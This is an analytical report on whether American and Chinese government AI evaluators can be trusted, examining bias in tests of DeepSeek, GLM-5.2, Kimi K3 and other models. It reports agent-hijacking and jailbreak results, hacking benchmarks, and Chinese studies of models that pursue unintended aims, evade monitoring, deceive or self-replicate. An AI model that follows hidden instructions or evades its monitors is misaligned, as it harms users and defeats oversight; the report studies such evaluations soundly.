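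Test results could in principle give a narrower reassurance, about whether people could misuse a current model. Barnett and Thiergart point out that for this purpose testers need only be better than the likely attackers at drawing out the model's abilities, and can have advantages such as access to a version without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart think current tests fall short of this. The testers' advantage also largely disappears once the weights are public, and it is doubtful in any case against a rival state's intelligence service.

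### When the proof is itself dangerous

The most convincing evidence for an alarm may be something that B should not hand over. A working attack on common software can be used as a weapon until someone fixes the flaw, and a rival state is better able than most to use it. B can solve part of this problem by waiting for the repair and then showing A what the model found. According to Ding, Anthropic published summary scores in April and sent the details of unrepaired flaws through coordinated disclosure, a procedure for telling software makers before the public. A laboratory protocol for a pathogen has no equivalent of a software patch, so for the gravest biological alarms A may have to rely on B's word, and therefore on its own estimate of B's motives.

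An alarm can also do harm without any technical detail, by revealing to a competitor that the sender has made progress. Ding models a laboratory with verified evidence of a danger and a rival deciding whether to speed up its research. The warning gives the rival a reason for caution, but also suggests that the rival may be falling behind. When that suggestion is strong enough, the rival sometimes speeds up. Laboratories with the most valuable lead lose the most when this happens, so they withhold warnings more often. If states behave similarly, A should expect the fewest alarms about the models that matter most, and should be less reassured by their absence.

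In the same model, voluntary warnings still reduce the expected risk, even after the rival speeds up, if the laboratory's only reward for speaking is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt both sides. That guarantee can fail when someone pays the laboratory to report. The model also assumes that the rival can still catch up, since news of an unbeatable lead would discourage it from trying. Ding finds that adding a narrower confidential channel to public warnings can sharply reduce the chance that each public warning sets off a race. The model involves two companies and undisputed evidence, whereas two governments would also have to agree that the danger was real.

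## Why a state's evaluator may favour its own companies

Officials judging a rival's test report need some idea of which safety problems the evaluator might hide and which it might invent. They can reasonably start with the evaluator's incentives, because governments often describe these in public documents while keeping the tests closed. But an incentive to distort a result is not evidence that anyone did so, and for both American and Chinese evaluators there is far more evidence of motive than of distortion.

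### Where the pressure comes from

A government that treats an AI company as a national champion has something to lose when its own evaluator publicly finds fault with the company's model. Without falsifying anything, the evaluator can limit that loss by testing other companies' models instead, describing weaknesses in mild terms, or reporting them only to the developer.

Exports give evaluators another reason to favour their own companies, since foreign customers may read a safety report as product information. According to NIST, CAISI is also the industry's main point of contact in the US government, and its duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. If CAISI reported that an American model was dangerous, it would help any foreign regulator who wanted to restrict that model. Chinese evaluators have a similar problem. Lingua Sinica's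 *DeepSeek's Democratic Deficit* recounts that China's embassy in Australia has praised DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, for accelerating "the democratization of the latest AI advancements". A ministry evaluator that found DeepSeek's models dangerous would contradict the country's diplomats.

Governments may also want to avoid alarm at home. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that China requires public-facing AI services to pass a government security review before launch. A state evaluator that later found an approved service dangerous would expose a failure of that review. In the United States, President Trump has argued that stronger regulation could let China overtake American companies (ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, 2026). A frightening official test result for an American model would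 strengthen the case for the rules he opposes.

A government that wants to ban a rival's products has the opposite incentive, to find danger in them. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report that compares Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and later had to remove at great public expense. Alongside security risks, the report finds that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative, and its first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". It also warns that Chinese models' behaviour can differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". That is true of hidden backdoors in any country's models, but when the warning is used to argue for a ban, no good test result could answer it.

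The last incentive is that evaluators depend on developers for access. CAISI's access to unreleased American models depends on voluntary agreements, including three signed in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A company that disliked a published result could stop cooperating. CAISI can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it without permission. So even an evaluator with no national loyalty would find it easier to publish criticism of foreign models than of domestic ones. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access in China, so the models Chinese evaluators can test most easily belong to Chinese companies, whose cooperation they need to test anything unreleased.

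These incentives do not protect every domestic company equally. In early 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of CAISI. Observers attributed his removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A foreign reader should therefore allow for pressure on CAISI to be lenient with some American companies and harsh with Anthropic.

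### The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, published on 30 September 2025, is the clearest case for studying these incentives. Trump's AI Action Plan had instructed the centre to study Chinese frontier models and publish evaluations of them. CAISI also had orders to assess the abilities of US and "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign AI, the state of international competition, and security flaws or "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems. The last duty covers only foreign systems, so the choice of what to test was lopsided before testing began.

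NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with academic institutions and federal agencies.

The best American model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every ability benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more.

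The security tests covered two kinds of attack. In the first, agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read while working for a user, such as an email. CAISI found that agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The announcement gives the ratio without the underlying rates. It could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, and the difference would matter a great deal to a company choosing a model.

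The other attack was jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model complies when it would otherwise refuse. With one common technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. These figures show how each model behaves, so they are more useful to a foreign reader than the hijacking ratio.

CAISI also counted "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives, and found four times as many in DeepSeek's answers as in the American models'. Its testers designed their own assessment for this because no standard one existed, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*. The remaining findings were commercial. One American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best to reach similar performance across 13 benchmarks, and downloads of DeepSeek models had grown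 by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

### What officials made of the results

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, presented the evaluation as a national victory. He said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that the result showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested four models from two American companies and three from one Chinese company, too few to support a claim about American AI in general, let alone foreign AI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* points out that the comparison left out xAI's Grok, an American model known for producing misinformation and hateful language.

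CAISI's report was more careful than Lutnick's statement. MeriTalk quotes the report's disclaimers that including a model did not "assert their superiority over any other model" and that its measurements had "methodological limitations". Someone who read only Lutnick's statement would get a much stronger conclusion than the testers published.

The cost finding shows how a claim can become broader as people repeat it, even if nobody acts in bad faith. CAISI compared the cost of one American model with that of DeepSeek's best, but NIST's announcement put the result under a heading about "comparable U.S. models". MeriTalk then wrote that DeepSeek models cost 35% more on average. That also gets the arithmetic wrong, because if the American model costs 35% less, DeepSeek's costs about 54% more.

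Eric Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, makes the fullest case against the evaluation, calling it "a political hit piece disguised as science". He has a stake of his own, since he builds models with the refusals taken out. His objections vary in strength:

- He argues that CAISI should have compared DeepSeek with other open models, such as Llama and Mistral, because open models generally have weaker safeguards. This is partly wrong, since gpt-oss is open-weight. But one open model is a thin basis for telling whether the weakness came from DeepSeek or from the way most open models are built.
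- He accuses NIST of blurring the difference between DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and its weights, which anyone can run offline. He is right that the evaluation is no evidence of spyware. The objection does not dispose of the finding on party narratives, though, because the censorship also appeared in locally run weights, as Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported. Lingua Sinica found that even versions that developers had retrained to remove censorship still repeated party claims.
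- He complains that CAISI did not test American models for American bias. This seems to me his best point, and nothing in the evaluation answers it. An American model that repeated its own government's misleading claims would have lost no marks.
- He objects to the private benchmarks, which outsiders cannot repeat. That applies to only part of the evaluation.

Hartford has a case against both what CAISI chose to compare and how officials described it, but his criticism gives no reason to think the 94% figure is wrong. Although the DeepSeek weights are public, he presents no rerun of the jailbreak or hijacking tests with different results.

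### Scoring ideology

American officials were testing Chinese models for ideology before CAISI published anything on the subject. In 2025 Reuters reviewed a memo on this work, a joint effort by the State and Commerce Departments, and the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard carried the story. Officials gave models including Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek's R1 standard lists of questions in Chinese and English, then scored whether each model engaged with a question and, if it did, how closely its answer followed Beijing's position. The Chinese models were significantly more likely than American ones to follow that position, for example by supporting China's claims in the South China Sea. The memo also describes more signs of censorship in each new version of the Chinese models.

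One State Department official told Reuters that the government might publish the test results to raise the alarm about ideologically slanted AI. This is unusually direct evidence of motive, because it gives the effect on readers as a reason to publish. It is weaker evidence about the results' accuracy. Beijing openly requires Chinese models to uphold "core socialist values", so an honest test would probably find much the same slant.

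Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency has since found something similar. Its report *Guided Intelligence* describes tests, in several languages, of China-linked models from ten companies, and concludes that using such chatbots increases exposure to official Chinese narratives. Sweden is a NATO member and hardly neutral, but it has no leading AI company to protect from DeepSeek.

CAISI (2025) evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and reported a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model agrees with when asked about them. CAISI had expanded the set of questions since its DeepSeek evaluation and warned readers not to compare the two sets of scores. An evaluator that only wanted to show a damaging trend would have had little reason to add that warning.

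It is harder to decide whether the score belongs in a safety report. CAISI marks models down for agreeing with the Chinese government, while some Chinese evaluators mark them down for answers that embarrass it, so a model is very unlikely to do well on both tests. The two governments roughly agree on what counts as dangerous in hacking or weapons.

### What CAISI stopped publishing

Accounts of CAISI's June 2026 pause in publishing largely trace back to Amrith Ramkumar's 9 June story in the Wall Street Journal, which relied on unnamed sources. According to Gizmodo's summary, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who ordered the pause, amid concern that people could misuse advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would continue to test models internally. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies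 were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

Two members of Congress objected, and both wanted more published criticism of Chinese models. Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on 26 June. He praised CAISI for showing publicly how Chinese models compared with American ones, and for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He complained that CAISI had stopped releasing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the Action Plan directed it to publish them "as appropriate". He also wanted to know by 1 September why CAISI had lost two directors in a few months, why officials had blocked its reports, and whether it would test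 future Chinese models for propaganda.

CAISI's later reports support part of Khanna's complaint. Its assessment of GLM-5.2, dated 8 July, has sections on general ability, cyber ability, agent security and safeguards, but none on party narratives. Khanna does not establish why that topic is missing. Officials may have doubted the measure, or the centre may have been short of staff. Washington was also preparing for talks with Beijing that summer, and a government in negotiations has a reason to go easy on the other side's models.

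The publication record suggests that the pause affected Chinese models less than American ones. CAISI (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, more than five weeks after the Journal's story. It then published reports on Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, according to NIST's list of the centre's publications. The other named models it has publicly assessed since its 2025 relaunch, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, are also Chinese. These reports include American models for comparison. The list also includes a joint pre-deployment test with UK AISI, but that was done when the centre was still the US AI Safety Institute.

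In May 2026 CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, the Miami Herald reported, but only a handful of its reports on named models are public. This is the best evidence of one-sidedness in the American record, though it points to selective publication rather than false results. There are innocent reasons for the gap. The president ordered the centre to publish on Chinese models, and companies that lend an unreleased model for testing usually expect discretion.

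### Control and warnings on the Chinese side

Like the US Commerce Department, China's industry ministry has conflicting roles. It promotes Chinese industry and oversees CAICT, which tests that industry's models. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities began building a national safety benchmark in July 2026, covering problems such as data leaks and false answers. A ministry that sets the test, supervises the tester and wants the companies to succeed can make a result more favourable in many ways without asking anyone to change a score.

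Developers are also involved in testing. CAICT works with the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, whose members include AI companies. Some institutions in CnAISDA, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, both build and test models. Evaluators need developers' expertise, and American evaluators rely on it too. But developers can also argue against including a test that their models would fail, and outsiders would see only the final list of tests.

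The industry ministry also runs the National Vulnerability Database, which issued the most specific Chinese warning about an American AI product. On 8 July 2026 the database reported a "backdoor" in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. According to Reuters, it said versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 contained a monitoring mechanism that could send users' location and identity-related data to remote servers without their consent. The timing was convenient, as Anthropic had accused Alibaba the month before of trying to copy its models, and Alibaba had ordered staff to stop using Anthropic's tools (Constantin 2026, *China and the US now warn against each other's AI*). In the week of the warning, two US House committees were investigating American companies that built on Chinese models.

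The warning still had a factual basis. *China warns of backdoor in Anthropic Claude Code* (Pakistan Today, 2026) reports that an engineer on Claude Code described the feature as an experiment to prevent abuse and said the company would remove it. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about whether to call it a backdoor. The database also told users they could uninstall the tool or upgrade to a version without the code. The ministry would hardly have recommended the upgrade if it had only wanted to drive out an American product.

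In June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security warned developers that grey-market services relaying their requests to foreign models risked privacy breaches and illicit data trading, according to Jiang (2026) in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*. In a September article the minister, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities that endangered China's critical infrastructure. Martin notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China, and did not discuss China's own cyber operations. Chen also called AI an "international public good" and criticised closed-source systems, a position that suits China's open-weight developers.

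Chen has obvious reasons to make American models sound dangerous, but figures from CAISI, the American evaluator, support him on Mythos. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes results from a benchmark in which models try to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Mythos Preview, an early version, scored 57% of the available points, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2.

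### How each side answers the other

Chinese officials have mostly responded to American findings by questioning American motives. When Reuters asked about the ideology memo, embassy spokesperson Liu Pengyu did not address it and said instead that China's system of AI governance balances "development and security". Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that Beijing also dismissed American accusations that Chinese companies extract abilities from US models, and accused Washington of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry".

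Chinese commentators have made the argument about motive at greater length. In September 2026 the journal 文化纵横 translated a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that called for the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese AI release. The editors warned readers that the report did not represent objective fact, and that its "security threats" ultimately served to lobby the American state to suppress China. Their point about how people in Washington use such assessments is fair, but it doesn't settle whether an assessment produced that way would be accurate.

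Anthropic's answer to the Claude Code warning had the same weakness. The company replied that users in China had never been authorised to use the tool (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*). That concerns who may use Claude Code, but the database's complaint was about what the tool transmitted. An official judging a disputed finding would learn more from a reply, even a hostile one, that addressed the measurement.

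### Results that do not fit simple bias

CAISI's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 contains both favourable and unfavourable findings, so its testers seem to have reported what they found rather than simply tried to make the model look bad. They tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none succeeded. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models, though less so than the American closed ones. It also ran the mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai recommends, without which the scores would have been 5–10% lower. The unfavourable findings included that GLM-5.2 never refused when testers asked it to develop working attacks, and that it answered more sensitive biological questions than the American models did.

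The assessment also weakens any claim that Chinese or open-weight models are inherently easy to hijack. Lutnick had generalised from DeepSeek to foreign AI, but another Chinese company's model did well on this kind of test within a year.

State bodies also publish unwelcome results about domestic models. CAICT has reported weaknesses in Chinese models, and CAISI publishes awkward results about American ones but presents them as a lead. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), each model attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. The evaluators write that Kimi K3 performs "significantly below" those models, which is a shortfall in a product ranking but also means that the American models are much better at breaking into networks. CAISI tested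 the American models with some safeguards switched off, so the figures describe their ability rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

National pride can work against the incentive to hide danger, because a high score on a hacking test improves a country's reputation in AI. Chinese state media treat scores as a measure of national standing. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) celebrated a gap of around 3% between the two countries' best models, the smallest on record. An evaluator who wants to flatter a domestic company has reason to report its model's abilities in full and to judge its safeguards leniently.

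## What Chinese evaluators publish and what outsiders can check

Three Chinese organisations regularly publish safety test results, and their ties to the state differ. CAICT is a think tank inside the industry ministry. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is a government-backed research institute. Its main aims are to support the Chinese AI industry and contribute technical breakthroughs, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that do similar work to the American and British evaluators. Concordia AI calls itself an independent social enterprise. CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory belong to CnAISDA, which does no testing of its own.

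### CAICT's safety benchmark

In April 2024 CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark, built with more than 30 companies, research institutes and universities. Its core topics are "red lines", social ethics and data security. By late 2025 the benchmark held over a million test items and more than 80 attack templates, according to CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）*, a report on the AI industry. In 2025 ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, checked whether three Chinese safety benchmarks were still active. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* singled out CAICT's for its regular updates.

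The most detailed results are for models that write code. CAICT's testers took fragments of real open-source software, turned them into risky tasks and added prompts designed to trick the model into writing something malicious. This produced more than 15,000 test items, covering nine programming languages and 13 methods of attack.

In July 2025 CAICT released results for 15 models from three Chinese companies: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Z.ai's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. It rated the risk "controllable" for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, noted that full results followed in a 58-page report that November.

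CAICT, which belongs to a Chinese ministry, rated eleven of fifteen domestic models as medium risk or worse. Foreign officials should take that seriously because it reflects badly on China's own companies. But ChinAI also found that CAICT anonymises most of its results, so the findings do less damage to any one company and outsiders have little to check. One result, for an unnamed Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, was a "200% surge" in harmful output under attack. Without a starting rate, that figure is as hard to interpret as CAISI's ratio for hijacked DeepSeek agents, though CAISI at least named the models.

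CAICT does name some models. In a joint test with the Chinese company Ant Group, it found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which it called a new type of content security risk. It also tested how often fifteen models state falsehoods as fact, and all of them did so more than 10% of the time, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

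For the 2026 round, CAICT invited Chinese companies to register their models for testing in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. The tests cover coding models, AI smartphones and development platforms, among other products. No results appear to have come out by early December. Registration creates a selection problem, because a company that expects a bad grade can choose not to register. Those that do register probably have a commercial reason, since *Chinese AISI Counterparts* notes that a good score helps to sell a product.

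### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk reports

The Shanghai AI Laboratory tests directly for catastrophic risks, and it includes American models. Its first report, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covered seven areas:

- cyber attack
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception and scheming
- AI research without human control
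- self-replication
- collusion between AI agents

The laboratory sorted models into green, yellow and red zones of rising risk and placed none in the red zone. For cyber attack and uncontrolled AI research, it placed every model in the green zone.

Version 1.5 followed in February 2026. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested 13 models, eight Chinese and five American. They updated five of the seven areas, leaving out collusion and biological and chemical risks. They also found that flawed examples making up just 1–5% of the training data could make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects.

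Their cyber test uses 32 practice environments. In 17, the model attacks one computer with one known flaw. Seven involve several computers, usually a mix of vulnerable and secure ones, and five require the model to break into one computer and use it to reach the next. In the last three, the target is behind a firewall of the kind companies use. Each model gets five attempts at a task and passes if any attempt retrieves a hidden piece of text. The overall score, from 0 to 1, is a weighted average of the scores for the four groups.

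Of the ten models with published cyber scores, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest at 0.335, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 0.280. The best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-max, scored 0.190. None completed the longest attack, because even the models that broke into the first computer stalled when they had to move to the next. Liu and colleagues concluded that such attacks were beyond the current state of the art. That conclusion was outdated within the year, when UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 and found that the most capable American models completed most of a long attack on a simulated network.

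Because the laboratory publishes its formula and the score for each group of tasks, an outsider can check the arithmetic. Some of it does not add up:

- The text says no model got past a firewall, but the results table credits Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.1 with one success in three.
- With seven pass-or-fail tasks, the lowest possible score above zero is 0.143. Three models have 0.05 on that group. Partial credit would explain the figure, but the stated rule doesn't allow any.
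- The text names ByteDance's Seed-OSS as the worst performer, with 0.075. Kimi K2 scored 0.063 and xAI's Grok-4 scored 0.012.

These errors look like careless editing rather than manipulation. Removing the firewall successes would lower Claude Sonnet 4.5's score to about 0.27 and GPT-5.2's to about 0.21, but the ten models would stay in the same order. The correction matters more for the claim about defences, since a model that can get past a working firewall threatens far more networks than one that can't. Grok-4's score also needs an explanation, because a foreign government would draw different conclusions depending on whether the model lacked the ability, refused the tasks or ran into a technical fault.

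### Concordia AI's monitoring

Concordia runs a monitoring platform that tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The platform covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each domain, Concordia scores each model's ability and safety separately, mostly from published benchmarks, and combines the two scores into a risk index.

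The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that the highest index on record had risen over the previous year by 31% for cyber attack, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. These figures describe the riskiest model to date, and such a record can only stay level or rise, so they reveal little about the typical new model. In Concordia's data, the index for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose and then fell in three of the four domains.

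Concordia found that four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, did better than human experts at finding errors in biological laboratory protocols. On one benchmark of harmful biological requests, only 15% of the models it tested refused more than 80% of the requests, while 35% refused fewer than 20%. Skill at finding such errors is also useful in ordinary research, so the worrying models are those that combine it with a low refusal rate.

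Concordia rated the GPT and Claude families as consistently low-risk in every domain, and only those two families always scored above 80 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks. A Chinese organisation biased towards its own country's companies would be unlikely to report those results.

Concordia has ties to the bodies it might be expected to check. In November 2026, its staff and employees of Z.ai jointly published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Concordia also co-wrote the framework on which the Shanghai laboratory's tests are based, and collected examples of good safety practice with CAICT. A foreign reader should therefore not count agreement among the three programmes as three independent confirmations.

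### A university test of loss of control

Some of the most careful Chinese work on loss of control comes from universities. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Chinese and three American models. Most of the team work at Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and one is at Cambridge. They scored each model on three factors: whether it pursues aims its users did not intend, whether it can do serious harm, and whether it can evade monitoring. They multiplied the three scores, so a very low score on any one makes the overall score low.

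To test whether the total score predicts behavior, the team ran 400 simulated cases in which a model could pursue a harmful aim. They counted a failure only if the model achieved the aim and a second AI model, acting as monitor, missed it. Across the 13 models, the correlation between score and failure rate was 0.84. With so few models, a standard 95% interval for that figure runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. For individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57, so the score is better at ranking models overall than at predicting what one will do in a given situation.

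Of two American models with similar abilities, GPT-5.2 failed relatively rarely and Google's Gemini 3 Pro failed more often. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to a difference in evading monitoring. They also found that Qwen models were more likely to pursue unintended aims when they reasoned before answering. The paper appeared almost a year after GPT-5.2 was released, so its method is more useful to officials than its ranking.

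### How far content control shapes the tests

Chinese companies must follow a technical standard for generative AI that names more than 30 safety risks. Many are familiar abroad, such as bias and leaks of personal data. Others concern how a model should answer questions about China's political system and history, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies therefore have a legal reason to want tests of what their models say.

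The legal pressure to test for catastrophic risks is weaker. An early draft of the standard mentioned "long-term risks", including deception by AI and the production of biological weapons. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the first draft of a more authoritative national version left these risks out. China's rules for frontier AI also do not require regular red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. ChinAI reports this based on an interview with Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor who works on AI governance.

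CAICT, the evaluator closest to the government, mostly tests for problems that affect compliance and sales. Its industry report discusses self-replication, but relies on work by researchers at Fudan University, who found that 11 of 32 models could copy themselves. Most results on catastrophic risks come from the Shanghai laboratory, Concordia and universities, which cannot speak for the state. These results matter most to foreign governments, but they have less official backing than CAICT's.

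CAICT tests for more than content control. It has checked whether coding models write malicious software on request, which is a danger in any country. Its original benchmark, from April 2024, also tested for "anti-human inclinations" and for something that *Chinese AISI Counterparts* translates as "appeals for rights" and ChinAI as "appeal for power". A model that asks for rights would worry officials to a very different degree than one that seeks power, and only the test items would show which CAICT meant. ChinAI initially judged that the benchmark had since narrowed, because a May 2025 update covered only false statements, but withdrew that judgement after finding the coding results.

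The term "red line" can also mean different things in translated documents. The Shanghai laboratory uses it for a level of catastrophic risk, while CAICT's industry report uses it for the limits of legal compliance, in a passage on content, data and ethics. "No model crossed a red line" could therefore refer to weapons or to censorship.

### One checklist for both countries

The table compares what each programme discloses about one set of results, and adds CAISI's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

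| Disclosure | CAICT, coding models (2025) | Shanghai AI Laboratory, cyber (2026) | Concordia, monitoring (2025) | CAISI, GLM-5.2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models named | Companies named, most results anonymous | Yes | Model families and top scorers | Yes |
| Versions fixed | Not for anonymous results | Mostly, but no date for Gemini 3 Pro or Grok-4 | For some models | Yes, open weights |
| Prompts and code released | Types of attack described | Main prompt in part, many public test environments | Mostly public benchmarks | Method appendices, but CAISI built one benchmark itself |
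| Scoring explained | Four risk grades | Formula given, but some scores do not fit it | Index built from ability and safety scores | Yes |
| Uncertainty given | None in ChinAI's summary | None for the cyber scores | None in the key findings | Standard errors |
| Failures reported | Yes, mostly without names | Yes, by model | Yes, partly by developer | Yes |
| Funding and industry roles stated | Company partners acknowledged | Authors' affiliation | Describes itself as independent | Government agency |

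CAISI does best on uncertainty and scoring. Its hijacking test combined four malicious tasks with three ways of reaching the AI agent: an email, a calendar event and a document. For each combination, CAISI picked the most effective attack on one set of examples and measured its success on another. Using separate examples keeps a lucky choice of attack from inflating the result. CAISI's charts also show standard errors. Huang and colleagues give error bars too, so their absence from other Chinese evaluations does not reflect a general national practice.

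Chinese evaluators' most distinctive practice is publishing grades without naming the models. A foreign reader can learn from CAICT that a Chinese model is high-risk, but not which one. This anonymity spares domestic companies embarrassment, but CAISI does the same for American companies by publishing almost nothing about their new models. Evaluators in both countries also build some of their own tests.

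### What foreign officials can use

Chinese results deserve more attention abroad than they get. The Shanghai laboratory and Concordia test American and Chinese models side by side on risks that both governments recognise, and they publish findings that do not consistently favour either country. Foreign companies that already use Qwen, GLM or DeepSeek models to write software could also learn of risks from CAICT's coding results.

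Reassuring results warrant more caution. The Shanghai laboratory's finding that models could not complete a long attack depended on five attempts and a limit of 150 steps, and newer models soon made that finding out of date. A CAICT certificate is even weaker evidence of safety, because companies volunteer for the test and the grade may mostly reflect content rules. Officials abroad could reasonably use the Chinese warnings to decide which models to test first, but they should not admit a model because it passed a Chinese test.

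The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) calls for coordinated safety tests that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". Its contributors include CAICT staff and employees of Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and MiniMax, though the text does not represent their institutions' positions. CAICT could move towards producing such evidence by publishing the names and versions of the two high-risk coding models and the thresholds for each grade. Many Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek models have open weights, so a foreign laboratory could then test the same ones.

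## How test design can skew a result without false data

A foreign laboratory could rerun a rival's safety test, get the same numbers and still misjudge the model. Every score depends on choices the evaluator makes before and after the test, and most of these choices have several defensible options. An evaluator that wants to protect its own country's companies can pick the options that suit them, but an honest evaluator can end up picking the same ones because they are cheaper or quicker.

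In a test of a harmful ability such as hacking, the main choices push the result in these directions:

| Choice | Makes the model look less dangerous | Makes the model look more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | An early or cut-down version | A version with extra training that the public never gets |
| Elicitation | Standard prompts and tools | Prompts and tools tuned to this model |
| Computing budget | Few attempts, tight limits | Many attempts, generous limits |
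| Safeguards | On, with refusals counted as failures | Off |
| Scoring | Credit only for complete success | Partial credit, or credit for cheating |
| Comparison group | The strongest models available | Older or weaker models |
| Selective reporting | The lowest of several scores | The highest of several scores |

### The assessment of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI faced most of these choices when they jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. They published a preliminary assessment a week after the model's release and disclosed many of their choices.

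One of their tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and awards credit for each stage on the way to a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading American models reached it on an average of 20 flaws.

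In the other test, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts. In earlier tests, the most capable closed models had succeeded in six and seven. With so few attempts, one success is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

The evaluators ran only some of their cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they don't explain. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, so the evaluators presumably had to use servers they did not control, and may not have wanted to send private tasks there. The missing tests matter most for the chart of overall cyber ability, where other models' positions combine several kinds of hacking task but Kimi K3's depends on ExploitBench alone. The evaluators gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error for that reason. Even so, a score on V8 flaws is weak evidence of how well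 a model can attack websites, and the missing tests could have moved Kimi K3 up or down.

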